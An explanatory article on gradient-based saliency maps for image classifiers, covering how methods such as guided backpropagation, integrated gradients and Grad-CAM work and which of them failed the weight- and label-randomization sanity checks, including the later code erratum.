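# Gradient saliency maps: what randomization and manipulation tests refuted, and what survived

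## What does a gradient saliency map compute?

A saliency map is an array with the same shape as a neural network's input that scores each pixel or token for its importance to one of the network's outputs. For images, it is usually shown as a heatmap over the input. In a gradient saliency map, each score comes from the derivative of the output with respect to an input value, which any software for training networks can already compute. These maps entered deep learning in 2013, and several variants were in use by 2017. From then on, researchers tested whether the maps depend on what a network has learned, and found that some popular ones hardly do.

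An image classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue. Its layers take weighted sums of their inputs and then apply a simple nonlinear function, usually the ReLU, max(0, t), which keeps positive values unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. The result is one raw score per class, called a logit, and a final softmax step turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. If S(x) is the logit for some class, such as "gazelle", on the image x, then the gradient of S is the list of its partial derivatives ∂S/∂xᵢ. Each one is the rate at which the gazelle logit changes when the input value xᵢ changes a little and the rest stay fixed.

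The function f = 3x₁ − 2x₂ equals −5 at the point (1, 4), and its gradient there is (3, −2). Multiplying each entry of the gradient by its input gives (3, −8). x₁ matters more according to the gradient, but x₂ matters more according to the product. Both rankings are correct because the scores measure different things. The gradient measures how f responds to a small change in each input, so raising x₁ by 0.01 raises f by 0.03, and raising x₂ by 0.01 lowers f by 0.02. The product splits the value of f between the inputs, since 3 and −8 add up to −5. Either kind of score is called an attribution, and a rule for computing such scores is an attribution method.

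Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, call a score local if it measures how the output responds to a small change in an input, and global if it measures how much each input contributed to the output. They illustrate the difference with a model of capital after ten years, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, with $100,000 invested in x₁ and $1,000 in x₂. An extra dollar would return nearly ten times as much in x₂ as in x₁, yet $105,000 of the final $115,000 came from x₁. In their view, someone who asks why a classifier chose "gazelle" usually wants the global score, which the plain gradient does not supply.

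### Where the gradient map came from

Gradient explanations predate their use on deep networks. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) defined the explanation of a single prediction as the gradient of the class probability at that data point. The sign of each entry shows whether raising that feature raises or lowers the probability, and its absolute size shows how strongly. The paper applied this method to Gaussian processes, support vector machines and nearest-neighbour classifiers, and one test case came from drug discovery, where chemists have to decide how to modify a candidate molecule. In the same year, Dumitru Erhan and colleagues at the University of Montreal used input gradients to adjust an image step by step until it activated a chosen neuron as strongly as possible. This produces a synthetic picture of what drives the neuron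 rather than an explanation of a particular photograph.

At Oxford, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, brought both techniques to a deep classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They started from the linear case. If S(x) = w·x + b, the size of each weight ranks the pixels. A deep network is far from linear, but close to a given image x₀ its first-order Taylor expansion is a linear function, and the weights of that function are the gradient at x₀. For a colour image they kept the largest magnitude among the three channels of each pixel:

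M(pixel) = max over channels of |∂S/∂x(pixel, channel)|

Computing the whole map takes one backward pass. Because of the absolute value, the map does not show whether a pixel supports the class or counts against it. They took S to be the logit. When they synthesised images for a class, they found the softmax probability a poor target, since it can rise just because the scores of other classes fall.

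Simonyan and colleagues entered the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest by feeding the maps to a colour segmentation algorithm to locate objects. Their top-5 error was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, but their method was not trained on marked object locations, as the winner's was. This is decent evidence that large gradients concentrate on the object, though part of the accuracy came from the segmentation step.

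### Three ways back through a ReLU

The software computes the gradient backwards, from the logit down through the layers to the pixels. Each ReLU received a value y on the forward pass and now receives a gradient R from the layers above. The slope of a ReLU is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones, so the true gradient keeps R where y was positive and sets it to zero elsewhere.

The deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, has a different rule because it had a different purpose. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) wanted to see which pattern in an image had activated a given unit deep inside a network. Zeiler and others had earlier built deconvnets for unsupervised learning, and he and Fergus attached one to an already trained classifier. The deconvnet runs the classifier's layers in reverse. Where the classifier kept only the maximum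 of a small neighbourhood (max-pooling), the deconvnet puts the signal back at the recorded position of that maximum. It then applies a ReLU to the signal itself, followed by the classifier's filters, flipped. Simonyan and colleagues showed that this is equivalent to ordinary backpropagation except at the ReLU, where the deconvnet uses the sign of R and not y.

Guided backpropagation applies both conditions, blocking the signal wherever y or R is negative. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced it in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), after finding that the deconvnet gave no sharp, recognisable images for the higher layers of their network, which had no max-pooling. Guided backpropagation did produce such images. The paper describes what both methods compute as "an imputed version" of the gradient. Both are forms of modified backpropagation, the general name for replacing the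 true gradient with another rule for passing scores backwards.

The notation below follows Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*. In it, 1[·] equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The numbers are the values each rule passes on for four combinations of y and R.

| Method | Signal sent back | y = 2, R = 5 | y = 2, R = −3 | y = −1, R = 4 | y = −1, R = −2 |
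|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | R · 1[y > 0] | 5 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| Deconvnet | R · 1[R > 0] | 5 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | R · 1[y > 0] · 1[R > 0] | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For example, let f = ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂), at the point (1, 1). The gradient is (1, −1), but the deconvnet and guided backpropagation both return (1, 0). Their maps omit x₂, even though it lowers the output as much as x₁ raises it. Springenberg and colleagues intended this, because they wanted to find the parts of an image that excite a neuron. It is a defect when the goal is to explain a decision, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) list it as one in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*.

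### The rest of the family

Gradient times input is the product from the worked example:

xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ

*Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) reported that multiplying the gradient by the input improves substantially on the plain gradient map, and interpreted the product as a first-order estimate of the effect of setting the input to zero. An input that is already zero therefore gets a score of zero, whatever the network does with it. If zero encodes black, the map will never highlight a black ball on a white background.

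Shrikumar and colleagues also pointed out that a ReLU that is off has zero gradient even when its being off is informative. More generally, a function can flatten out. Take f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays there. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, and so is gradient times input, although x is the only thing that could have raised the output. Integrated gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, avoids this by averaging the gradient along the straight line from a baseline x′, an input such as a black image that stands for the absence of features:

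(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

With a baseline of 0, the function has slope 1 over the first half of the path to x = 2 and slope 0 over the rest. The average slope is ½, and multiplying it by the distance from the baseline gives 2 × ½ = 1, the full rise of the function. Sundararajan and colleagues derived the method from axioms. Its scores depend on the choice of baseline.

SmoothGrad averages over a neighbourhood instead of a path. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, add random Gaussian noise to the image n times, compute a gradient map M for each noisy copy, and take the mean:

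(1/n) · Σ M(x + noise), with noise drawn from N(0, σ²)

Grad-CAM stops before it reaches the pixels. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the last convolutional layer, whose feature maps A₁, A₂, … still have a spatial layout, and average the gradient of the logit over all positions of each one to get its weight αₖ. The map is the weighted sum, with negative values set to zero:

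αₖ = mean over positions of ∂S/∂Aₖ, map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖ)

The result is coarse, 14 × 14 cells for the networks they used. Guided Grad-CAM enlarges it to the size of the image and multiplies it, pixel by pixel, with the guided backpropagation map:

Guided Grad-CAM = enlarged Grad-CAM × guided backpropagation

On the linear function f = 3x₁ − 2x₂, these methods produce only two different maps. Deconvnet, guided backpropagation and SmoothGrad (with any number of samples) all give the gradient, (3, −2), because there is no ReLU to treat differently and the gradient is the same everywhere. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives (3, −8), the same as gradient times input. Grad-CAM does not apply because it needs a convolutional layer. SmoothGrad, the deconvnet and guided backpropagation differ from the gradient only where a network is nonlinear, and the same condition applies for integrated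 gradients with a zero baseline to differ from gradient times input.

### Noise, and the taste for clean pictures

In gradient maps of real classifiers, the bright pixels cluster loosely around the object, with speckle over everything else. Smilkov and colleagues thought the speckle probably arises because the derivative fluctuates at very small scales, though they allowed that the scattered pixels might really be central to the network's decision. They moved an image along a segment so short that its two ends look identical to a person. The classifier was correct all the way, but the partial derivatives with respect to a single pixel still varied widely.

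Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, looked for noise that could not be informative. They replaced the upper left corner of every training image in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with a 10 × 10 patch of random pixels unrelated to the label, and trained a network on the result. The gradient in the patch was still nonzero, consistently across test images, and they concluded that saliency maps can be "untruthful". That word is too strong, because a nonzero derivative means that the logit would shift if the patch changed, and a trained network may well have such a leftover sensitivity. The experiment shows that a pixel can have a nonzero gradient without carrying evidence about the class, so it is unsafe to read brightness as "the network relied on this". Kim and colleagues note that not all of the noise need come from irrelevant features. *Training Feature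 Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), which applies SmoothGrad to its own maps, still calls it uncertain whether the noise encodes real features of the model or only the limits of the method.

With no agreed explanation of the noise, and no ground truth to compare a map with, researchers judged maps by eye. Springenberg and colleagues recommended guided backpropagation for its sharper visualisations. Smilkov and colleagues went through 200 images and judged whether the highlights fell on the object and not the background. They also chose their noise level, 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, by eye. But a person knows where the object is and will prefer a map that highlights it. Ancona and colleagues warned that such judging penalises methods that may reflect the network's behaviour more closely. Visual judgement also favours multiplying the gradient by the input, since a crisp edge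 in the photograph will appear in the product whether or not the gradient has one.

Early evidence suggested that a map could look better without being more informative. Selvaraju and colleagues used photographs that each contained two kinds of object, showed 43 online workers a map made for one of the two, and asked which object it was for. Guided backpropagation makes more attractive pictures than the deconvnet, but the workers were right 44% of the time with guided backpropagation and 53% with the deconvnet. With Guided Grad-CAM they were right 61% of the time. Nie and colleagues later compared maps for different logits on the same image of a tabby cat. The speckled gradient map changed greatly from one class to another, while the clean maps of the deconvnet and guided backpropagation stayed almost the same.

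Faithfulness is the degree to which an attribution reflects what the model actually computes. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They argue that human judgement should play no part in measuring faithfulness, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and not need the explanation. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. In their hypothetical example, a system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions, but the highlights would not show which words the model relied on. Jacovi and Goldberg also propose measuring faithfulness by degree rather than as all or nothing, because any explanation simpler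 than the model loses something and a determined critic can always find a counterexample.

Measuring how faithful a map is requires a stand-in for the truth. Selvaraju and colleagues used occlusion, which masks patches of the image and records how much the score changes. Over 2,510 images, the rank correlation with the occlusion maps was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. They correctly concluded that Grad-CAM did better, but both correlations are low, and occlusion relies on its own assumptions. A decade later, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, in which different stand-ins can lead to different conclusions.

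### What people wanted the maps for

Much of the early interest was practical. Zeiler and Fergus used their deconvnet to inspect the best-known ImageNet classifier of the time. They saw that its first filters missed the middle frequencies and that its second layer had aliasing artefacts, so they changed the filter size and spacing, which improved accuracy. Sundararajan and colleagues imagined a doctor who sees which part of a scan led to a model's recommendation and can compensate for the model's weaknesses.

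People most hoped to use saliency maps to catch models that get the right answer for the wrong reason. A common example, which Wang and colleagues repeat, is a classifier that told huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to distinguish doctors from nurses on 250 images of each from a search engine. It did well on further images from the same source but reached only 82% accuracy on a separate test set. Grad-CAM highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the training set, 78% of the doctor images showed men and 93% of the nurse images showed women. After Selvaraju and colleagues added female doctors and male nurses, keeping the number of images per class the same, accuracy rose to 90%.

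The map suggested a hypothesis, which the image counts and the retraining then supported. Counting the training images would have suggested the same hypothesis, so the case is weak evidence that the map is accurate in detail. It does show that a map used this way must change with the network's weights, because the weights are the only difference between a network that has learned to use hair and one that has learned to use stethoscopes.

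## What did the randomization tests do, and which methods failed them?

If a saliency map stays the same when a network's weights are replaced with random numbers, the map was not showing anything the network had learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) based a test on this observation in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Their second test compares the maps from a normally trained network with those from a network trained on shuffled labels. They applied both tests to most of the methods described above, including the gradient, integrated gradients, Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation.

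Every explanation method is invariant to some changes in the model or its training data, meaning that its maps stay the same. Many of these invariances are harmless. For example, adding 5 to every logit changes neither the gradient nor the prediction. An invariance counts against a method only if the task requires the map to change. Someone debugging a network needs a map that depends on the weights, while someone studying how a network connects CT scans with diagnoses needs one that depends on the diagnoses in the training data. If the map looks the same for a network trained on randomly reassigned diagnoses, it explains nothing about that connection. A method that fails a randomization test is therefore unfit for tasks that need its maps to depend on what was randomized, though it may still suit others.

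Passing the tests proves much less than failing them. A procedure that used the weights to seed a random number generator would give a new map for every network, so it would pass both tests without explaining anything. One of the paper's reviewers made a similar point in a report published by NIPS (2018), writing that the tests can identify bad explanations but can't really identify good ones.

### Randomizing weights and labels

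Adebayo and colleagues ran most of their tests on Inception v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, and on two small networks, one convolutional and one not, trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothes).

Cascading randomization starts with a trained network and the saliency map it gives for an image. The test puts random weights in the top layer, which outputs the logits, and computes the map again. It then randomizes the block of layers below as well, and continues down to the convolution that receives the pixels, comparing each new map with the original. Inception v3 took 17 stages. Each stage replaced all the filter weights, biases and normalization variables in a block with values drawn from a truncated normal distribution. A uniform distribution gave the same results.

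After the first stage, the network still computes the features it learned, but their connection to the classes is arbitrary. A map that does not change at this stage may still depend on learned features, but it cannot explain why the network preferred one class to another. Some of what the network learned remains until the last stage is complete.

Independent randomization replaces one layer at a time and leaves the others as trained, which isolates how much the map depends on each layer. Its results agreed with those of the cascading version.

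For the label randomization test, Adebayo and colleagues permuted the labels of the training images and trained the same architecture on them until its training accuracy exceeded 95%. Because the permuted labels are unrelated to the images, the network can only memorise them, and its accuracy on new images is no better than guessing. The researchers then computed maps for the same test images from this network and from one trained on the true labels. They got the idea from earlier work by Chiyuan Zhang and others, which showed that deep networks can easily fit random labels.

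### How similar are two maps?

They scaled each map to the range from −1 to 1 and compared maps using four measures of similarity. Two of these are Spearman rank correlations, which rank the pixels of each map by score and correlate the rankings. A correlation of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. One version ranks pixels by the absolute value of the score and the other keeps the signs, so the two can give very different results. For example, comparing the scores (1, −2, −3, 4) with (1, 2, 3, 4) gives a correlation of 1 with absolute values but only 0.2 with signs.

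The other two measures come from image processing, and Adebayo and colleagues used them only for ImageNet because they suit natural images. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two maps through a moving window, here five pixels wide, and is high where brightness, contrast and pattern agree. A histogram of oriented gradients (HOG) records the directions in which brightness changes within each 16 × 16 pixel cell, and the measure is the correlation between the two maps' histograms. The gradients in HOG are differences between neighbouring pixels, not derivatives of the network's output.

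To find out how unrelated maps score, they compared real maps for 50 ImageNet images with masks of random Gaussian noise. For the gradient, integrated gradients and gradient times input, the average score on each of the four measures was within 0.005 of zero. The highest average they found between two noise masks was 0.078, on the HOG measure. Two maps that score well above these values have something in common, but not necessarily something the network learned. For example, two maps of the same bird may both contain its outline. Noise contains no outlines, so this comparison does not show how high unrelated maps of the same image would score.

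### Which maps changed

| Method | Weights randomized | Labels shuffled | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Map changes substantially, as does SmoothGrad | Pass |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and becomes more disconnected | Pass |
| Integrated gradients, gradient times input | Image structure stays, signed correlation falls to about 0 | Signs change, image structure stays | Mixed |
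| Guided backpropagation | No change (later corrected) | Map changes but still covers the object | Fail |
| Guided Grad-CAM | No change (later corrected) | Not described separately | Fail |

Adebayo and colleagues reported that guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps showed no change on any network or dataset, however much of the network they randomized. As a medical example, they trained an Inception v4 network to predict a child's age in months from an X-ray of the bones, using X-rays from a Radiological Society of North America competition. They made a guided backpropagation map of one X-ray with the trained network and another with a copy whose weights were completely random, and found the two "virtually indistinguishable". Both maps outlined the bones neatly, so a doctor could not have told from them which network had learned to judge age.

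Integrated gradients and gradient times input were harder to judge. In their maps for a photograph of a junco, a small songbird, the bird's shape was still visible after several blocks of randomization. SSIM, HOG and the correlation of absolute values reflected this similarity, but the signed correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The maps still highlighted many of the same pixels but no longer showed whether each pixel counted for or against the class.

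On Inception v3, the signed correlations for these two methods matched the plain gradient's, which passed, so by that measure they are just as sensitive to the weights. They differ from the gradient because they multiply by the image, which does not change when the weights do. Adebayo and colleagues isolated this effect without using a network. They multiplied a photograph x, pixel by pixel, by two arrays of random numbers, u and v, and compared the products x ⊙ u and x ⊙ v. On ImageNet images the products stayed similar even when the random arrays differed drastically, because a pixel with the value zero gets a score of zero in both, and a pixel with a large value tends to get a large score in both.

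An analyst who displays only absolute values could therefore mistake a map from a random network for a real one. The risk is greatest on MNIST, where the background is zero and only the digit can have a nonzero score. One reviewer thought the real problem was that these products treat zero as special. In MNIST zero means no pen stroke, but in a photograph it means black, and the reviewer saw no reason to treat black differently from grey or white.

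The results also depend on the similarity measure, and Adebayo and colleagues set no numerical threshold for passing. Grad-CAM's SSIM scores stayed among the highest, along with those of the two methods that failed. Its maps are coarse and smooth, which may keep their structural similarity high. Grad-CAM therefore passed less clearly than the gradient did.

Four of the authors had earlier judged the gradient more harshly. In a workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), they ran both weight tests on 200 images per dataset and measured only Spearman correlation. For the gradient and integrated gradients, the correlation dropped at first and then remained steady through the middle blocks of Inception v3. They concluded that random networks produce maps "both visually and quantitatively similar" to those of trained ones. Mukund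 Sundararajan and Ankur Taly, two of the inventors of integrated gradients, then published a critical note. Less than a year after the workshop paper, the NeurIPS paper replaced it and dropped most of the general claim that maps do not depend on weights. The NeurIPS paper reports correlations with and without signs, and the gradient passes its tests.

### The error in the guided backpropagation maps

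Guided Grad-CAM is the product of a Grad-CAM map and a guided backpropagation map, so it has to be zero wherever Grad-CAM is zero. The reviewer who doubted that the tests could identify good explanations pointed out that in one image in the submitted paper, Guided Grad-CAM gave weight to the top left corner although Grad-CAM gave it none. The Guided Grad-CAM maps looked the same, "pixel for pixel", as the guided backpropagation maps next to them. The reviewer also noticed that the paper described guided backpropagation as setting activations, rather than gradients, to zero, and asked, "Was the implementation correct?" The published version describes the rule correctly but still reports no change in either method.

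The original code for both methods was incorrect. *When Explanations Lie*, by Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), mentions the flaws, according to *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods* (2023), which attributes this information to Adebayo. In the 2023 paper's own tests, both kinds of map had changed when the bottom layers were randomized.

Adebayo and colleagues later added an erratum to their public code and revised the online version of the paper in 2020. They withdrew the claim that guided backpropagation is completely invariant to the network's weights. Randomizing the higher layers still leaves its map unchanged, but randomizing the lower layers distorts it. They also found that the map from a completely random network still closely resembles the input image. They maintained that their overall findings had not changed. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023),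 a textbook, also warns that earlier versions of the paper gave more extreme results. The bone-age comparison dates from before the correction and used a completely random network, so its two maps probably differ more than the published figure suggests.

*Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods* says it is unclear whether Adebayo and colleagues would have drawn the same conclusions with correct code. They would not have reported total invariance, but invariance to the higher layers is enough to rule out guided backpropagation as an explanation of a decision. In an ordinary classifier, the logits for "husky" and "wolf" share every weight below the last layer and differ only in their last-layer weights, so a method that does not respond to that layer cannot show why the network predicted one rather than the other.

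Sixt and colleagues also found this narrower failure when they independently ran the cascading test with other software on three networks, using 200 images. Guided backpropagation maps stayed identical when the researchers randomized the last layer. The deconvnet also failed, as did several variants of layer-wise relevance propagation, a family of methods that passes a score backwards and divides it among each neuron's inputs. Of the modified backpropagation methods in the study, only DeepLIFT passed. It measures how activations differ from those for a reference input and lets positive and negative scores affect each other on the way back.

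### What shuffled labels can show

The label test gave less clear results than the weight tests. Training the network on shuffled labels changed the guided backpropagation map, but the map still gave positive scores to most of the digit. The maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input changed mainly in sign and kept the shape of the digit. Adebayo and colleagues warned that an analyst judging by eye could easily accept the maps of a network that had learned nothing general about digits.

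Another reviewer was not convinced that similar maps prove a method is insensitive to the labels. The reviewer argued that a network trained on random labels has to memorise thousands of images, and the features it uses to tell them apart could be the same ones that help a network trained on the true labels to classify them. If both networks rely on the strokes of a digit, a faithful method should highlight the strokes in both. The reviewer agreed that one would hope to see some difference between the maps. After a revision added more methods and ImageNet results, the reviewer raised the rating to 8 but still thought the paper lacked a thorough discussion of this test.

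The objection is strong on MNIST, where the images contain little besides the digit. It doesn't apply to the weight tests, because a network with random weights hasn't had to learn any features. The weight tests are therefore better evidence against guided backpropagation, while the label test mostly shows how easily people are satisfied with a map. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) extended the criticism to the choice of tasks, which they argued confounds the comparison.

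### Edges without learning

An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness in an image. It uses no network or training data, so it would fail both tests completely. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with the saliency maps for three photographs, of a junco, corn and a wheaten terrier, and found some of the maps strikingly similar to it. The closest matches came from guided backpropagation and its variants. They also erased everything but the edges from an image and computed the maps again. For guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, the new maps looked much like the old ones.

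Networks process edges and shapes, as a third reviewer objected, so a faithful saliency map could well resemble the output of an edge detector. This reviewer asked for a simple correlation analysis and rated the paper marginally below acceptance, partly because it lacked such numbers. The published appendix does give SSIM and HOG values for the comparison. But the case against guided backpropagation depends on the randomization, because edges that appear without any learning cannot be evidence of what a network has learned. The comparison with the edge detector mainly explains why people were misled, because edges often coincide with the object and viewers read them as reasons for the prediction.

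To find out where such edges come from, Adebayo and colleagues worked through two models small enough to solve by hand. In a linear model f(x) = w·x, the gradient is w. Random weights therefore give a map of white noise, and the gradient passes the test. For integrated gradients with baseline x′ they derived:

(x − x′) ⊙ ∫₀¹ wα dα = (x − x′) ⊙ w/2

The factor of ½ in the paper's formula is a mistake. The gradient of a linear function is w at every point of the path, so the integral is ∫₀¹ w dα = w, and the correct result is (x − x′) ⊙ w. Integrated gradients always satisfies completeness, which means the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′). For the function 3x₁ − 2x₂ at the point (1, 4), with a baseline of zero, the correct scores are 3 and −8, which add up to the output, −5. The paper's formula gives 1.5 and −4, which add up to −2.5. The error does not affect the argument, because halving every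 score changes neither their order nor the map's appearance. With random weights, the map is a noisy copy of the image with or without the ½.

The second model has one convolutional layer. It slides a 3 × 3 filter w over a grey image, applies a ReLU at each position, and adds up the results:

l(x) = Σᵢⱼ ReLU((w ∗ x)ᵢⱼ)

Let aᵢⱼ be 1 where the ReLU is on and 0 where it is off. Away from the border of the image, the gradient for a pixel is then

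∂l/∂xᵢⱼ = Σₖ Σₘ aᵢ₊ₖ,ⱼ₊ₘ wₖₘ, with k and m running from −1 to 1

For a given filter, the gradient depends only on which of the nine ReLUs around the pixel are on. In a uniform part of the image they are all on or all off, so every pixel there has the same gradient. Near an edge, some may be on and others off, which changes the gradient.

The same thing happens in a single row of pixels. Suppose the pixels have the value 1 up to some point and 5 after it, and the filter computes 2xᵢ − xᵢ₊₁. The result is −3 at the last dark pixel and positive everywhere else, so only that pixel's ReLU is off. The gradient of the summed ReLU outputs is −1 at the last dark pixel, 2 at the first bright pixel, and 1 at every other pixel, dark or bright. The map therefore marks the edge even though the filter is untrained.

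If the row goes from bright to dark, though, all the ReLUs stay on, the gradient is 1 everywhere, and the map shows no edge. The analysis explains how edges can appear, but it does not show that the gradient detects edges in general. The reviewer who had found the coding error called the argument "rather hand wavy" and pointed to maps that included many parts of the bird away from its edges. The reviewer who had questioned the label test objected that a network with one convolutional layer is little more than an edge detector followed by a sum, so a map that shows edges may be a correct explanation of it.

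The one-layer analysis concerns the plain gradient, which passed the tests on Inception v3, so it cannot explain why guided backpropagation draws clean edges in a deep network while the gradient produces speckle. Adebayo and colleagues suggest only that a similar principle may apply to stacked layers. The theory of Nie and colleagues deals with guided backpropagation specifically.

### What a failure rules out

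A network with random weights still extracts features from an image, because its architecture favours some patterns over others and its convolutions treat every part of the image alike. In one experiment cited by the workshop paper, a simple classifier using the features of a random convolutional network misread only 2% of MNIST digits. A map that does not respond to the weights might therefore still reveal something about the architecture. Adebayo and colleagues accept this, but would use such a map only where knowing the architecture is enough for a useful explanation. The map would not help someone find out whether a trained network relies on snow or on fur.

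Their abstract goes further and calls some methods "independent both of the model and of the data generating process". That claim was too strong even before the erratum, since the architecture is part of the model. The reviewer who found the coding error had advised them to write "model parameters" instead of "properties of the model". In their more careful conclusion, they hoped the tests would lead to stricter evaluation of new methods and did not offer them as "a verdict on existing methods".

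Researchers have since used the tests in that way. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) introduces an image classifier with its own saliency maps and tests them with cascading randomization. The maps' correlation with the originals fell when the classification layer was randomized, then levelled off as lower layers were randomized too. The maps therefore respond to the classification layer, to which guided backpropagation is insensitive. A map needs this sensitivity to explain a decision, but having it doesn't establish that the map highlights the right pixels.

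## Why does guided backpropagation redraw the image?

Guided backpropagation blocks every negative signal at a ReLU on the way back to the input. A network with two hidden units is enough to show what this discards. Let the input be x = (2, 1), and let

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), output = h₁ − h₂

Both units are on, with h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 3, so the output is −2. The gradient is (1, −1) from h₁ minus (1, 1) from h₂, or (0, −2). Because h₂ has a negative weight in the output, guided backpropagation blocks the signal to it and returns (1, −1).

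Changing the output to h₁ − 5h₂ lowers its value from −2 to −14 and changes the gradient to (−4, −6). Guided backpropagation still returns (1, −1), as it would for any negative weight on h₂. So h₂ contributes nothing to the map, even though it now affects the output far more than h₁ does.

This shows how a map can miss a change in the last layer. Explaining why the map of a photograph looks like the photograph requires considering many more hidden units.

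### A warning from Oxford

Zeiler and Fergus noted that a deconvnet picture resembles a small piece of the original image. They reasoned that the picture implicitly shows which parts of the image are discriminative, because they had trained the classifier to tell classes apart. In *Salient deconvolutional networks* (2016), Mahendran and Vedaldi checked whether such pictures depend on the neuron they are supposed to describe.

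A backward pass through a network takes two inputs, the neuron to start from and a record of which ReLUs were on and which position held the maximum in each max-pooling window during the forward pass. Mahendran and Vedaldi held this record fixed and changed the starting point in AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier. They started from the most active neuron, then a random one, then a random positive mixture of all the neurons in the layer. The resulting images barely differed, especially for deep layers, whether they used the deconvnet, the plain gradient, or a hybrid with the same ReLU rule as guided backpropagation.

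They compared the record to the phase of a Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves. Phase determines where the waves line up, and amplitude is how strong they are. An image with its phases intact and its amplitudes randomized still shows its edges. The record stores where filters responded but not how strongly, and that is enough to recover outlines.

The way researchers chose images helped hide the problem. Zeiler and Fergus searched a large collection for images that strongly activated a given neuron. Any picture made from such an image will look typical of the neuron, even if the backward pass does not depend on the neuron at all.

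The maps were still good at finding objects. Mahendran and Vedaldi passed them to a segmentation algorithm and compared the results with hand-marked objects in 4,276 images. With AlexNet, the overlap was 57% for the gradient and 56% for the hybrid, against 46% for a fixed blob that was the same for every image. AlexNet had learned fewer than half of the object categories. The gradient and the hybrid therefore pick out whatever object is prominent, largely regardless of which class the analyst chooses.

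For the gradient, this seems to contradict Nie and colleagues, who found that gradient maps change greatly from one class to another and even cite Mahendran and Vedaldi's paper in support. Mahendran and Vedaldi judged the change by eye on a few images, whereas Nie and colleagues measured the distance between the maps for two random classes on 10,000 images. That distance was much larger for the gradient than for the deconvnet or guided backpropagation. Both findings may be right, because the bright region of a gradient map can stay on the same object while the individual pixel values inside it change.

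### How random filters add up to the input

Nie and colleagues explained the pictures mathematically, starting with a three-layer network made up of the image, one convolutional layer with ReLUs, and a fully connected layer that produces the logits. They assumed that all the weights are drawn independently from a zero-mean Gaussian, and proved that with enough filters, the guided backpropagation map approximates the input image for every class. The true gradient instead approximates random noise.

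The proof starts from a single patch of the image, y. A filter w switches its ReLU on when w · y is positive, meaning the filter points roughly the same way as the patch. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, illustrate the idea with eight filters in two dimensions. For example, if the filters have length 1 and are spaced 45 degrees apart, starting at (1, 0), and the patch is (2, 1), four of them are on: (1, 0), (0.71, 0.71), (0, 1) and (0.71, −0.71). These four add up to (2.41, 1), which is about four degrees away from the patch, whereas all eight add up to zero. The sum of the active filters resembles the patch because only filters that roughly align with the patch are active.

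A backward pass multiplies each active filter by the signal v that comes back to it from the logit. In a random network, half of these signals are negative. The gradient keeps them, so the active filters cancel each other out. Guided backpropagation discards them, and the remaining ones all push in the direction of the patch. If c is the standard deviation of the weights, the average contribution of a filter is

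E[max(v, 0)] · E[w · 1[w · y > 0]] = (c/√(2π)) · (c/√(2π)) · y/‖y‖ = (c²/2π) · y/‖y‖

Nothing on the right depends on the class. For the gradient, the first factor is E[v], which is zero.

Nie and colleagues assume that all patches have about the same length ‖y‖, in which case putting them back in their places rebuilds the image. In real photographs, the lengths vary. The formula divides each patch by its own length, so a dim patch comes back as strongly as a bright one. The map therefore keeps the local pattern better than the brightness, which is one reason to read "approximates the input" loosely.

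Small filters matter because the number of filters needed grows with filter size. Nie and colleagues estimate that number at roughly p/ε², where p is the number of weights in a filter and ε is the error allowed. A 3 × 3 filter over three colour channels has 27 weights, so an error of 0.1 takes about 27/0.01 = 2,700 filters, which they describe as at most on the order of a thousand. A unit in a fully connected layer that takes a whole 224 × 224 colour image as input has 150,528 weights, and the same estimate gives about 15 million units.

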